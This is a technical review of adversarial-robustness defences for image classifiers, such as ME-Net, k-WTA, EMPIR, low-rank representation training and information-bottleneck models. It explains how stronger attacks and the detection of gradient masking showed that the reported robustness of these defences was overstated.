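Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture over 40%, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. This is probably because the training attack used only one mask per step, so it missed the most damaging perturbations and the network never learned to resist them. The SVHN results are doubtful for the same reason, although Tramèr and colleagues re-tested only CIFAR-10.

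They did not re-test the adversarially trained nuclear-norm version, which had produced the 52.8%, because no trained copy was available and they estimated that training one would take around ten years of processor time. The original paper reported almost the same figure for adversarially trained USVT (51.9%), so there is little reason to expect a much better result from the nuclear-norm version.

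Tramèr and colleagues also found some evidence in the defence's favour. When they removed the preprocessing and attacked only the network behind it, they could not push its accuracy below 10%. Ordinarily trained networks fall to 0% at this budget, so 10% suggests some robustness, even though random guessing among ten classes would score the same. The network's gradients also looked meaningful to a person, which is typical of adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues thought this supported the idea that training on masked and rebuilt images encourages somewhat more robust representations, but they left open whether a stronger attack would succeed.

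Tramèr and colleagues found that USVT barely reconstructed the CIFAR-10 images, and its output was roughly the same as the masked input. The small amount of robustness in that network may therefore come from training on images with missing pixels rather than from low-rank reconstruction.

### The robust sparse Fourier transform

In *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) considered an attacker with an ℓ0 budget, which limits how many pixels may change but not by how much. Putting stickers on a road sign is a physical example of such an attack. Their defence represents an image by its $k$ largest coefficients in the discrete cosine transform, the transform used in JPEG. They trained networks on images compressed this way, with $k=40$ for MNIST (handwritten digits) and $k=35$ for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), both of which have images of 28 × 28 pixels.

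Compression alone would not stop this attacker, because a single pixel with an extreme value affects many of the coefficients. The defence therefore tries to separate the image from the corruption. Let $y$ be the attacked image, $F$ the transform and $t$ the number of changed pixels. Starting from zero, the algorithm repeatedly updates an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the image's coefficients and an estimate $e$ of the corruption:

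$$\hat{x}^{[i+1]} = \left(F(y-e^{[i]})\right)_{h(k)}, \qquad e^{[i+1]} = \left(y-F^{-1}\hat{x}^{[i]}\right)_{h(t)}.$$

The subscript $h(k)$ means the algorithm keeps the $k$ entries of largest magnitude and sets the others to zero. The first update subtracts the estimated corruption and compresses what remains. The second compares the attacked image with the compressed one and treats the $t$ largest differences as the attacker's changes.

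Bafna and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the main coefficients closely if the image is nearly sparse and $kt$ is small enough relative to the number of pixels $n$. The proof is of limited help at the sizes they tested because, with its constants written out, it needs roughly $3\sqrt{kt/n}\le 0.19$. For MNIST, with $n=784$ and $k=40$, the left-hand side is 0.68 even when the attacker changes only one pixel. The algorithm may still work beyond the range of the proof, but experiments have to establish that.

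The experiments used two attacks. JSMA changes a fixed number of influential pixels, and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) ℓ0 attack searches for the smallest set of pixels it can change to fool the network. Bafna and colleagues gave the correction algorithm the number of pixels that the C&W attack had changed in each image, but not their positions.

| Images and attack | Unaltered | Attacked | After correction |
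|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JSMA, 55 pixels | 98.7% | 31.1% | 77.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| MNIST, C&W | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, C&W | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |

Both attacks ignored the correction step. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might reverse-engineer the algorithm but thought it unclear how, "as our defense is non-differentiable". Tramèr and colleagues found that it was already differentiable. Unlike rounding, selecting the largest coefficients leaves the selected values unchanged, so small changes in them still affect the output and an attacker can use the gradient. They rewrote the procedure in a library that computes gradients automatically and ran the C&W attack on the complete defence. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network, so the defence provided no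 measurable protection.

The original claim of 77.7% accuracy after 55 pixel changes was also implausible. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read an MNIST digit differently.

Bafna and colleagues adapted the method to adversarial patches, conspicuous circular images that make a network label almost anything a toaster. Their version tries each square block of the image as the patch's possible location and chooses the block that leaves the simplest remaining image. On 700 ImageNet photographs, it raised accuracy from 12.0% to 59.7%. Accuracy without a patch was 76.4%. Tramèr and colleagues did not report testing this version. The patch was not designed to evade the correction, so the result has the same weakness as the others.

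### k-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes a defence, k-WTA, that is meant to make adversarial examples hard to find but not to eliminate them. It replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps the $k$ largest values in a whole layer and sets the others to zero. Each layer keeps a fixed fraction γ of its values, called the sparsity ratio, so if γ is 0.1, $k$ is 100 for a layer with 1,000 outputs.

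Suppose a layer produces the values 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00, and $k=2$. The activation function passes on 5.00 and 3.01. If a tiny change to the input raises the third value to 3.02, the function passes on that value instead of 3.01. The next layer then receives about the same number through a different set of weights, so its output can change abruptly. Later layers may also select different values.

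Xiao and colleagues showed that such jumps are densely packed in input space when the layers are wide. They argued that the jumps are sparse in weight space, so the network can still learn by gradient descent. They knew that BPDA had broken earlier defences based on masked gradients, but they knew of no smooth approximation to k-WTA. They expected the errors of any such approximation to accumulate from layer to layer until the attack failed.

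With γ = 0.1, they claimed 13.1% accuracy at 8/255 for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Their attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps. Their black-box test used a transfer attack from a separately trained copy, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) likewise describes this attack as weak and not adaptive. Networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally when trained from different starting weights, so a perturbation computed on one often fails on another.

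Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate wildly. The attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the network's scores along a random direction, the scores stayed flat for short stretches and then jumped suddenly, even though the input changed by at most 0.1%. The gradient gives only the slope within one stretch, so it barely helps predict the effect of a perturbation many times larger than that stretch.

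The attack got around this by estimating the slope over a wider area. At each step it averaged the results of 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps, the ordinarily trained network had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 0.16%. As with ME-Net, adding the defence had destroyed the robustness gained from adversarial training. The attack requires about two million evaluations per image, so k-WTA does increase the computation an attacker needs, but it does not eliminate adversarial examples.

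### EMPIR

*EMPIR* (2020) combines low-precision networks, intended to provide robustness, with full-precision networks, intended to provide accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 version uses one full-precision network and two networks with 2-bit activations, which can take only four values. One of these two has 4-bit weights and the other has 2-bit weights. The majority vote of the three networks decides the label.

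The original evaluation reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about 25/255. A smaller budget restricts the attacker, so this result implied at least 13.5% accuracy at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1.5% at 8/255 by averaging the class probabilities from the three networks and running 100 steps of PGD on the average.

This attack worked, although they had expected it to need improvement because the average can differ from the vote. Suppose two networks give the correct class a probability of 0.4 and a wrong class 0.6, while the third gives the correct class a probability of 1. The average is still 0.6 for the correct class and 0.4 for the wrong one, but the wrong class has already won the vote. An attack on the average may therefore keep using its budget on the third network for no benefit.

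Tramèr and colleagues do not identify a single cause for the original result. The code already contained a BPDA-style approximation for the low-precision steps, so missing gradients do not fully explain it. They had expected a carefully implemented attack on the whole ensemble to succeed, and it did. The vote offers limited protection because one of its three members is an ordinary network. An attacker who fools that member then needs only one low-precision network to give the same wrong answer.

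### What the four failures share

All four defences looked robust because the original attacks failed to find adversarial examples that existed. The successful attacks were close to ordinary gradient descent on the complete defence. The attacks on ME-Net and k-WTA needed averaging, the one on the sparse Fourier transform needed an implementation that exposed its gradients, and the one on EMPIR needed a simple combined loss. The developers of twelve of the thirteen re-tested defences confirmed to Tramèr and colleagues that the evaluations were accurate.

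Adversarial training depends on finding damaging perturbations. The two failures with adversarial training show that a defence that obstructs this search also deprives the network of useful training examples. A developer who then tests the network with the same weak attack will see high accuracy and may conclude that the defence and adversarial training reinforce each other.

Standard automated tests would not have revealed the full weakness of every defence. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They also warned against treating their own attacks as templates, because one can always build a defence that stops a particular attack without being robust.

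They did not claim the underlying techniques are worthless, but later related defences have not yet clearly succeeded. MeanSparse lost its apparent gain under BPDA. Diffusion purification, which resembles ME-Net but rebuilds the damaged image with a far more capable model, lost most of its accuracy when Räber and colleagues attacked a weakened version.

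## Training a network to have low-rank representations

ME-Net and JPEG compress the image before it reaches the network. A defender can instead train the network so that its representations occupy few dimensions, hoping that a perturbation can then move them in fewer directions. Sanyal, Kanade and Torr (2018) proposed a way to do this in *Low Rank Structure of Learned Representations*. A later revision, which added Dokania as a fourth author and was retitled *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, focused on adversarial examples. It reported 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for a network trained without adversarial examples. That is higher than the 73.71% of the best network on RobustBench, which used adversarial training.

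### The training objective

The main experiments use ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, image classifiers with four blocks of layers and a final linear layer that turns the representation into class scores. The representation has 16,384 values after the third block of ResNet-18, 512 after its fourth, and 2,048 after the fourth block of ResNet-50. If the representations of all $n$ training images form the rows of a matrix $A$, the rank of $A$ is the number of dimensions they span. The direct approach would be to minimise the usual loss while holding the rank of $A$ at some small number $r$.

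This is impractical because $A$, with 50,000 images and 16,384 values per image, has over 800 million entries, and computing its singular values repeatedly during training would take far too long. Training also uses batches of only 128 images here, and low rank within every batch does not guarantee low rank overall. For example, 390 batches that each occupy 10 dimensions could together occupy 3,900.

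Sanyal and colleagues therefore put the constraint on an auxiliary matrix $W$, which has one row and one column for each value in the representation. Writing $a_i$ for the representation of image $i$ and θ for the network's weights, they minimise

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|W^{\top}(a_i+b)-(a_i+b)\right\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|1-\|a_i\|_2\Big| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{rank}(W)\le r.$$

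$L$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. The reconstruction term, weighted by $\lambda_1$, measures how much each representation changes when it passes through $W$. Since $W$ has rank at most $r$, its outputs lie in a subspace of at most $r$ dimensions. If the reconstruction error were zero for every image, every $a_i+b$ would lie in that subspace, and the representations $a_i$ would lie in the same subspace shifted by $-b$. The vector $b$ therefore allows the representations to lie in a subspace that doesn't pass through the origin. All batches share the same $W$, so the penalty pushes their representations toward the same subspace.

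The term weighted by $\lambda_2$ penalises representations whose length differs from 1, which stops the network from shrinking them towards zero. Without this term, the network could halve every $a_i+b$ and double the next layer's weights to compensate, which would cut the reconstruction error to a quarter without lowering the rank.

Training updates the network and $W$ by gradient descent, and after every ten updates it replaces $W$ with a nearby matrix of rank $r$. The exact replacement keeps only the $r$ largest singular values. Because this is slow for a large matrix, Sanyal and colleagues used the Nyström method, which estimates the leading singular values from a random sample of columns. They set $r$ to 100 before the final layer and 500 before the fourth block, and found that the precise value mattered little. The representations had a lower rank than the target. In ResNet-18, about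 10 singular values accounted for almost all the variation after the fourth block.

Training uses $W$ only to compute the penalty on the representation, which passes unchanged to the next layer. $W$ therefore affects the network only through the gradient of the penalty, which training adds to the gradient of the classification loss. After training, the developer can discard $W$ and $b$, leaving an ordinary ResNet with different weights.

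Sanyal and colleagues also tried inserting a low-rank matrix as a real layer, a bottleneck that every representation must pass through. This often made training unstable. The bottleneck multiplies the gradients that reach earlier layers, so until training has fitted it to the directions that matter, it can block information needed to train those layers.

### How far the representations compress

Sanyal and colleagues tested how much information remained by projecting representations from trained networks onto their leading principal components and training a linear classifier on the result. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups.

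| Network and task | Dimensions | Ordinary training | Low-rank training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 in 20 groups | 2,048 | 75.6% | 78.1% |
| | 10 | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| | 5 | 48% | 72% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, before the fourth block | 16,384 | 90.7% | 91.14% |
| | 20 | 76.9% | 88.5% |
| | 10 | 61.7% | 75% |

Five of the 2,048 dimensions were enough for 72% accuracy, about six points below the full representation. The regulariser clearly works as a compression method on ResNets. However, these figures are all for unaltered images, so they don't measure robustness to attacks.

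The benefit was much smaller for VGG19. Its representation before the first of its last three layers has 512 values. After ordinary training, 10 of the representation's principal components gave 89.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.79% after low-rank training. Ordinary training can therefore produce representations of low approximate rank. If low rank were enough for robustness, some ordinarily trained networks should already be robust, which makes the size of the reported gains more surprising.

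Low-rank training also discards some information. Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the 20 broad groups, then used its representations to predict the 100 original classes. Accuracy was 52% with ordinary training and 48% with low-rank training, so the low-rank network kept somewhat less detail about differences within a group.

### The reported robustness

The main attack was PGD, starting from the unaltered image and running for 7 or 20 steps. Against the 20-step attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, low-rank training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.0% to 78.5%. ResNet-18 improved much less, from 26.7% to 31.3% or 37.6% in its two regularised versions, one with the penalty only before the final layer and one with a further penalty before the fourth block. At 16/255, the regularised ResNet-50 was nearly ten times as accurate as the ordinary one.

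Sanyal and colleagues compared their low-rank training with three methods that simplify the weights instead of the representations. SNIP prunes weights. Spectral normalisation limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix. Stable rank normalisation also reduces the stable rank, a softened version of the rank that equals the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Low-rank training gave much higher accuracy under PGD than any of the three, and Sanyal and colleagues concluded that compressing the representation improves robustness far more than compressing the weights does.

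The distinction is real, because low-rank weights do not produce low-rank representations. Most networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values by zero, and this can raise the rank:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left has rank one because its second row is the negative of its first, but the matrix on the right has rank two. When Sanyal and colleagues reduced the inputs to an activation function to rank 100, the outputs had full rank again, and the first 100 singular values explained only 94% of the variation. It is less certain whether the regulariser improves robustness more than the other methods do, because their ranking depends on the same PGD attack.

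The bottleneck network complicates the idea that low rank explains robustness. Its representations cannot exceed the chosen rank, yet it was no more robust than the ordinary network and sometimes less. An attacker needed about twice as much perturbation to make the regularised ResNet-18 misclassify half the test images as to do the same to either of the others. Sanyal and colleagues attribute the bottleneck network's result to the bottleneck's effect on training. That may be right, but then something other than low rank must account for the difference between the regularised and bottleneck networks.

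On images with strong Gaussian noise added to each pixel with probability 0.4, low-rank training raised accuracy from 57.7% to about 75% for ResNet-18 and from 69.7% to 75.1% for ResNet-50. With noise on every pixel, all the networks scored between 7% and 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Measurements of "layer cushion", a quantity from work on generalisation, also suggested that the regularised layers damp noise better. These results don't show how the networks respond to adversarial perturbations.

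### Transfer attacks that beat the white-box attack

Sanyal and colleagues recognised that low-rank structure might mask gradients, so they also computed attacks on the ordinary network and transferred them to the regularised one. Their results for the regularised ResNet-50 after 20 steps allow a direct comparison of transferred attacks with those computed on the network itself.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy, white-box attack | Accuracy, transfer attack |
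|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 23.6% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20/255 | 16.5% | 11.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results show two standard warning signs of gradient masking. The transfer attack lowered accuracy far more than the white-box attack did, and white-box accuracy fell by only 1.9 points when the budget grew from 8/255 to 20/255. The white-box attack missed an adversarial example within the budget for at least 21.7% of the test images at 8/255 and at least 56% at 20/255. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 56.8% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 20/255, and trying both attacks on every image might lower these limits further.

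This interpretation is based on the published tables, not on a new attack. Sanyal and colleagues took the same results as clear evidence that the representations are robust, because the regularised network outperformed the ordinary one in every setting.

Even the 56.8% that the regularised network kept under the transfer attack is well above the ordinary ResNet-50's 31.0%, so the advantage deserves some weight. But the tests were unequal, because the attacker computed the perturbations on the ordinary network and so tailored them to it. A second ordinary network, trained from different starting weights, would probably partly resist them too. Testing one would show how much of the gap comes from the low-rank penalty.

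The CIFAR-100 results are less impressive. At 8/255, the white-box attack left the ordinary network with 21.8% accuracy and the regularised one with 23.6%, a gain of under two points, compared with more than 47 on CIFAR-10. The transfer attack was weaker than the white-box attack at this budget, as it should be. At 16/255 the transfer attack was stronger, leaving 15.0% accuracy compared with 17.8% under the white-box attack, and the difference was larger at 20/255.

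For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the warning sign appears in the DeepFool results but not in the accuracies under PGD. Sanyal and colleagues measured how large a perturbation DeepFool needed, as a fraction of the image's Euclidean length, to fool the network on 99% of a sample of test images. In the transfer version, the attacker followed the ordinary network's gradients until the perturbation fooled the regularised network.

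| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | DeepFool, white-box | DeepFool, transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.016 | – |
| Penalty at one layer | 0.17 | 0.047 |
| Penalty at two layers | 0.18 | 0.055 |

The white-box column suggests that an attacker needs 11 times as much perturbation after low-rank training, but in the transfer column the figure is only about three times. A threefold advantage would still be useful if it held up, but the transfer attack was made for a different network, so the true figure could be lower.

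The ResNet-18 accuracies have a different problem, which is that the attack was probably weak. The ordinary network had no defence, yet it kept 26.7% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Gomes ran PGD for 25 steps at the same budget on an ordinary ResNet-18 and reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. The 31.3% and 37.6% for the regularised versions may therefore also be far too high. Even if they are accurate, they are lower than what adversarial training achieves with a similar network. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that seven fast forms of adversarial training left 40% to 45% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a much stronger attack.

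In an experiment in the appendix to Sanyal and colleagues' paper, some images that had been pushed into a wrong class returned to the right one as the attack continued. Fewer images were therefore misclassified at a given step than had been misclassified at some point during the attack, and Sanyal and colleagues concluded that an attack that stops at its first success is significantly stronger than one that runs for a fixed number of steps. Few images would have returned if each step had reliably raised the loss, so the gradients apparently predicted poorly how the loss would change over a single step.

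Sanyal and colleagues also replaced the final layer with a newly trained linear classifier. In the regularised ResNet-18, the new classifier correctly classified 35% to 55% of the white-box adversarial examples that had fooled the network, compared with 1% to 4% in the ordinary network. They took this as further evidence of robustness. But the attacks targeted the original final layer, so this was also a transfer test, and a slightly different decision boundary can easily correct errors caused by perturbations that stop just past the original one.

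### Masking caused by the weights alone

A network's weights alone can mask its gradients, even when the network contains no rounding, no randomness and, once $W$ is gone, no extra layer. Gomes tested a network whose developer had trained it normally except for clipping the gradients used to update its weights. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 11.5% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, even TRADES, a well-established relative of adversarial training, masks gradients at some settings of batch size and learning rate.

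Low-rank training may weaken gradient-based attacks by making the network overconfident. Sanyal and colleagues plotted the representations in two dimensions and found that low-rank training separated the clusters more clearly. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the network may be confident enough for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to vanish. An attack that uses gradients from the ordinary network would avoid this problem. Nobody seems to have checked whether the gradients vanished for this reason.

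AutoAttack would be a good check, since some of its attacks still work on overconfident networks. The regularised network is deterministic and differentiable at test time, so AutoAttack would need no special adaptation, and the network is much easier to test than ME-Net or a learned codec. But nobody appears to have published an independent re-test with AutoAttack, and the true robust accuracy of these networks remains unknown.

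### Whether fewer dimensions should help

*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) gives a theoretical argument for low-dimensional representations. It considers inputs whose label depends on only $k$ directions, where the remaining directions are independent of both the label and those $k$. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best representation for a robust classifier consists of the same $k$ directions that are best for ordinary classification. Intuitively, a classifier that relies on any other direction gains no information about the label and gives the attacker another direction to exploit.

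The result does not carry over easily to photographs, where minor directions may well help to predict the label. After finding the $k$ directions, one still has to learn a function of them that resists perturbations within those $k$ dimensions.

The low-rank penalty restricts where the representations of training images lie, but not how far a small change to an image can move its representation. Ten dimensions are enough to separate the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so an attacker may be able to move a representation from one class to another without leaving those dimensions. The network also no longer uses $W$ at test time, so nothing keeps the representation of an attacked image in the subspace.

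Merging features can even reduce robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied a simplified problem with two classes made up of $k$ clusters in total. The cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. They proved that when a two-layer network is trained by gradient descent, each neuron for the positive class learns roughly the average of all the positive centres, and each neuron for the negative class learns roughly the average of all the negative ones.

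The cost is easy to calculate if the scatter within clusters is ignored. Let $w$ be the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. An image at a positive centre $\mu$ gets the score $w\cdot\mu = d$, and $w$ has length $\sqrt{kd}$, so a perturbation of length

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

brings the score to zero. A network that devotes a separate neuron to each cluster can resist perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the number of clusters. The averaging network needs only two directions and the more robust one needs $k$, so in this problem the lower-dimensional solution is the more fragile.

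Li and colleagues proved that the same kind of network learns the robust solution when trained with labels for the individual clusters instead of the two classes. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, finer labels also improved robustness. The low-rank penalty may have the opposite effect to finer labels, since the regularised ResNet-50 was worse at distinguishing the original classes within each broad group. This account also fits Huang, Chen and Lin's finding that a more robust network spread its useful information over 22 components instead of 9.

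The disagreement is partly because "low-dimensional" can refer to different things. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) calls the link between effective rank and robustness "nuanced and context-dependent". It cites Langenberg and co-authors, who found that adversarial training tends to produce low-rank weight matrices and that penalising their nuclear norm improved adversarial robustness. In its own experiments, networks with a higher effective rank were more robust to injected noise.

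Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of something else again: the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They called this set the perceptual manifold. They sampled it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident, and then computed the participation ratio

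$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. If the samples spread equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of a single class it was about 10. Almost any image is then close to something the network would confidently call a cat.

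Across 18 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust. This is a correlation, and none of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension, so adversarial training may have caused both the robustness and the lower dimension. A network can also be considerably robust without a large reduction in dimension. One with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class.

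Salvatore and colleagues' result does not support low-rank representations in particular, because compressing a representation can enlarge the set of inputs that map to it. If a network began by projecting a CIFAR-10 image onto 100 dimensions, changing the image along the other 2,972 would not affect the output. The perceptual manifold of every class would extend in all of those directions, within the limits on pixel values.

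## Information bottleneck training

Low-rank training limits how many dimensions a representation occupies. This is a crude measure of compression, since a single number with enough decimal places could encode a whole image. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, instead calls for a representation that predicts the label well while retaining as little information as possible about the input.

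The amount of information here is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. An MNIST label is worth about 3.3 bits, because there are ten roughly equally common digits and $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the representation, training should maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X),$$

where β sets the price of each bit that $Z$ retains about the image.

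### The variational loss

Computing $I(Z;X)$ exactly requires the distribution of $Z$ over all possible images, which is out of reach for a deep network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced it with a bound that a network can compute one image at a time. Their network, known as VIB, does not turn image $x_n$ into a fixed vector. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of $K$ values and draws $z$ at random from the resulting Gaussian distribution, $p(z|x_n)$. A final layer, $q$, predicts the label $y_n$ from $z$. Training minimises

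$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z|x_n)}\big[-\log q(y_n|z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over the noise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the image's Gaussian is from a fixed prior $r(z)$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. If every image's Gaussian equaled $r(z)$, the divergence would be zero and $z$ would contain no information about the image. The divergence averaged over the data is an upper bound on $I(Z;X)$.

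A coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$ nats to the divergence. A mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 9.1 bits, while a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 adds only 0.7. Raising β pushes the network towards smaller means and more noise, so the Gaussians of different images overlap. Overlap within a class does little harm, but if β is too high, the Gaussians of different classes overlap too.

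On MNIST, with $K=256$, Alemi and colleagues got their lowest error rate, 1.13%, when β was between 0.001 and 0.01 and the representation retained roughly 10 to 100 bits per image. An ordinary network's error rate was 1.38%. When β was above about 0.01, fewer than 3.3 bits remained and the error rate rose sharply. On ImageNet, they trained a bottleneck on features from a pretrained network. It reached 80.12% accuracy with about 45 bits per image, compared with 78.87% and over 10,000 bits when β was 0. The bottleneck compresses the representation and seems to improve generalisation slightly.

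### The claims of robustness

Alemi and colleagues expected the noise to help against attacks as well, because a small, idiosyncratic perturbation would not easily pass through it. They tested this on 1,000 MNIST images with the ℓ2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the length of the perturbation. Ordinary networks fell to 0% accuracy, while VIB networks did significantly better over a broad range of β. However, some of the advantage remained when β was practically zero, so compression cannot explain all of it. They attributed the advantage that remained to the mathematical form of their classifier.

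"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" (VIB) tested an attack on ImageNet that tried to make networks label 30 images as a soccer ball. The attack always succeeded against the networks without a bottleneck but only 17 times against VIB, which the paper reported as resisting 43.3% of attacks. The other 13 images were still misclassified, so VIB's accuracy under attack was zero. The perturbations used against VIB were three times as long as those needed for the original pretrained network. This would be a real gain in robustness if the attack had found the shortest perturbations that work, but unreliable gradients can cause an attack to find longer ones.

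A refinement, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), led to stronger claims. VIB's penalty on $I(Z;X)$ also charges for information about the label, which the network needs. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, penalised only what $Z$ reveals about the image beyond its label. In practice, each class gets its own Gaussian with a learned centre $\mu_y$ in place of the fixed prior. In the simplest version, where all the Gaussians have standard deviation 1, the penalty on an image with mean representation $f(x)$ is

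$$\tfrac12\,\|f(x)-\mu_y\|^2,$$

multiplied by a weight $e^{-\rho}$. Lowering ρ pulls the images of each class more strongly towards a single point.

Fischer hypothesised that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples partly because they retain too much information about the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, the networks trained at ρ = 0 retained 3.3 bits, exactly the amount of information in the label, as the theory predicted. Accuracy under PGD attacks rose as ρ fell.

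*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) reported that many networks trained with the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) were more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255. The CEB networks were trained without adversarial examples and had 93.9% to 95.1% accuracy on unaltered images, versus 87.3% for the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, CEB raised the accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 0.09% to 17.09% under a PGD attack targeting a random wrong class.

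Two details of the CIFAR-10 results should have raised doubts. First, the gains depended on removing batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training. CEB networks that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. Second, an ordinary network without batch normalisation kept 66% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack that reduced the adversarially trained network to 45.7%. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to generalise to a new type of attack. It seems more likely that the attack was failing on the ordinary network, since undefended networks usually lose nearly all their accuracy at perturbation sizes that adversarially trained ones partly withstand.

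Fischer argued that gradient masking didn't explain the robustness, because transfer attacks did less damage than white-box attacks. But a weak transfer attack doesn't rule out masking. One of the two source networks was itself a CEB network, so its gradients may have been just as unreliable.

### The re-test

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) trained new VIB and CEB networks and tested them against stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Alemi, who had worked on both methods, was a co-author.

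On MNIST, VIB again showed large gains under FGSM. But some networks stayed above 10% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, enough to turn every image uniform grey. Korshunova and colleagues then ran 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.2 from several random starting points. With enough restarts, VIB's accuracy fell to zero. At a budget of 0.1, VIB could be less robust than the ordinary network when the attack used restarts.

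The CIFAR-10 experiments used ten networks at each setting, each trained from different random weights. Under the 20-step PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues had used, some undefended networks scored above the 45.8% reported for an adversarially trained one. Results under this attack therefore cannot support the claim that CEB is better than adversarial training.

The stronger test combined AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, each with 100 steps and 5 restarts, and MultiTargeted, a PGD variant, with 200 steps and 10 restarts. At a perturbation size of 8/255, every ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0%. The accuracy of the CEB networks varied widely with their starting weights, and the best reached 15.8%.

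Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss around test images for that best network and found it very flat, which explains why attacks on the cross-entropy loss made little progress. CEB's penalty may contribute to this flatness by pulling each class towards a single point and so making the network overconfident.

"A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models" concluded that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence and that gradient masking had probably inflated the earlier results. It left open whether the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) provides any benefit, because some CEB networks did clearly better than ordinary ones. The 15.8% accuracy under attack may overstate robustness, since it is the best result from many training runs and all three attacks relied on gradients. A query-only attack such as Square might have lowered it further.

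### An average cannot protect a chosen point

The theory behind the defence also has a gap, which is visible when the mutual information is written as

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]\Big].$$

The information penalty is an average over images, weighted by how often each occurs. An attacker can choose an image that may almost never occur naturally. If such images made up one in a million and each contributed 20 bits, they would add only 0.00002 bits to the average. In ordinary training they don't appear, so the loss places no constraint on how the network represents them.

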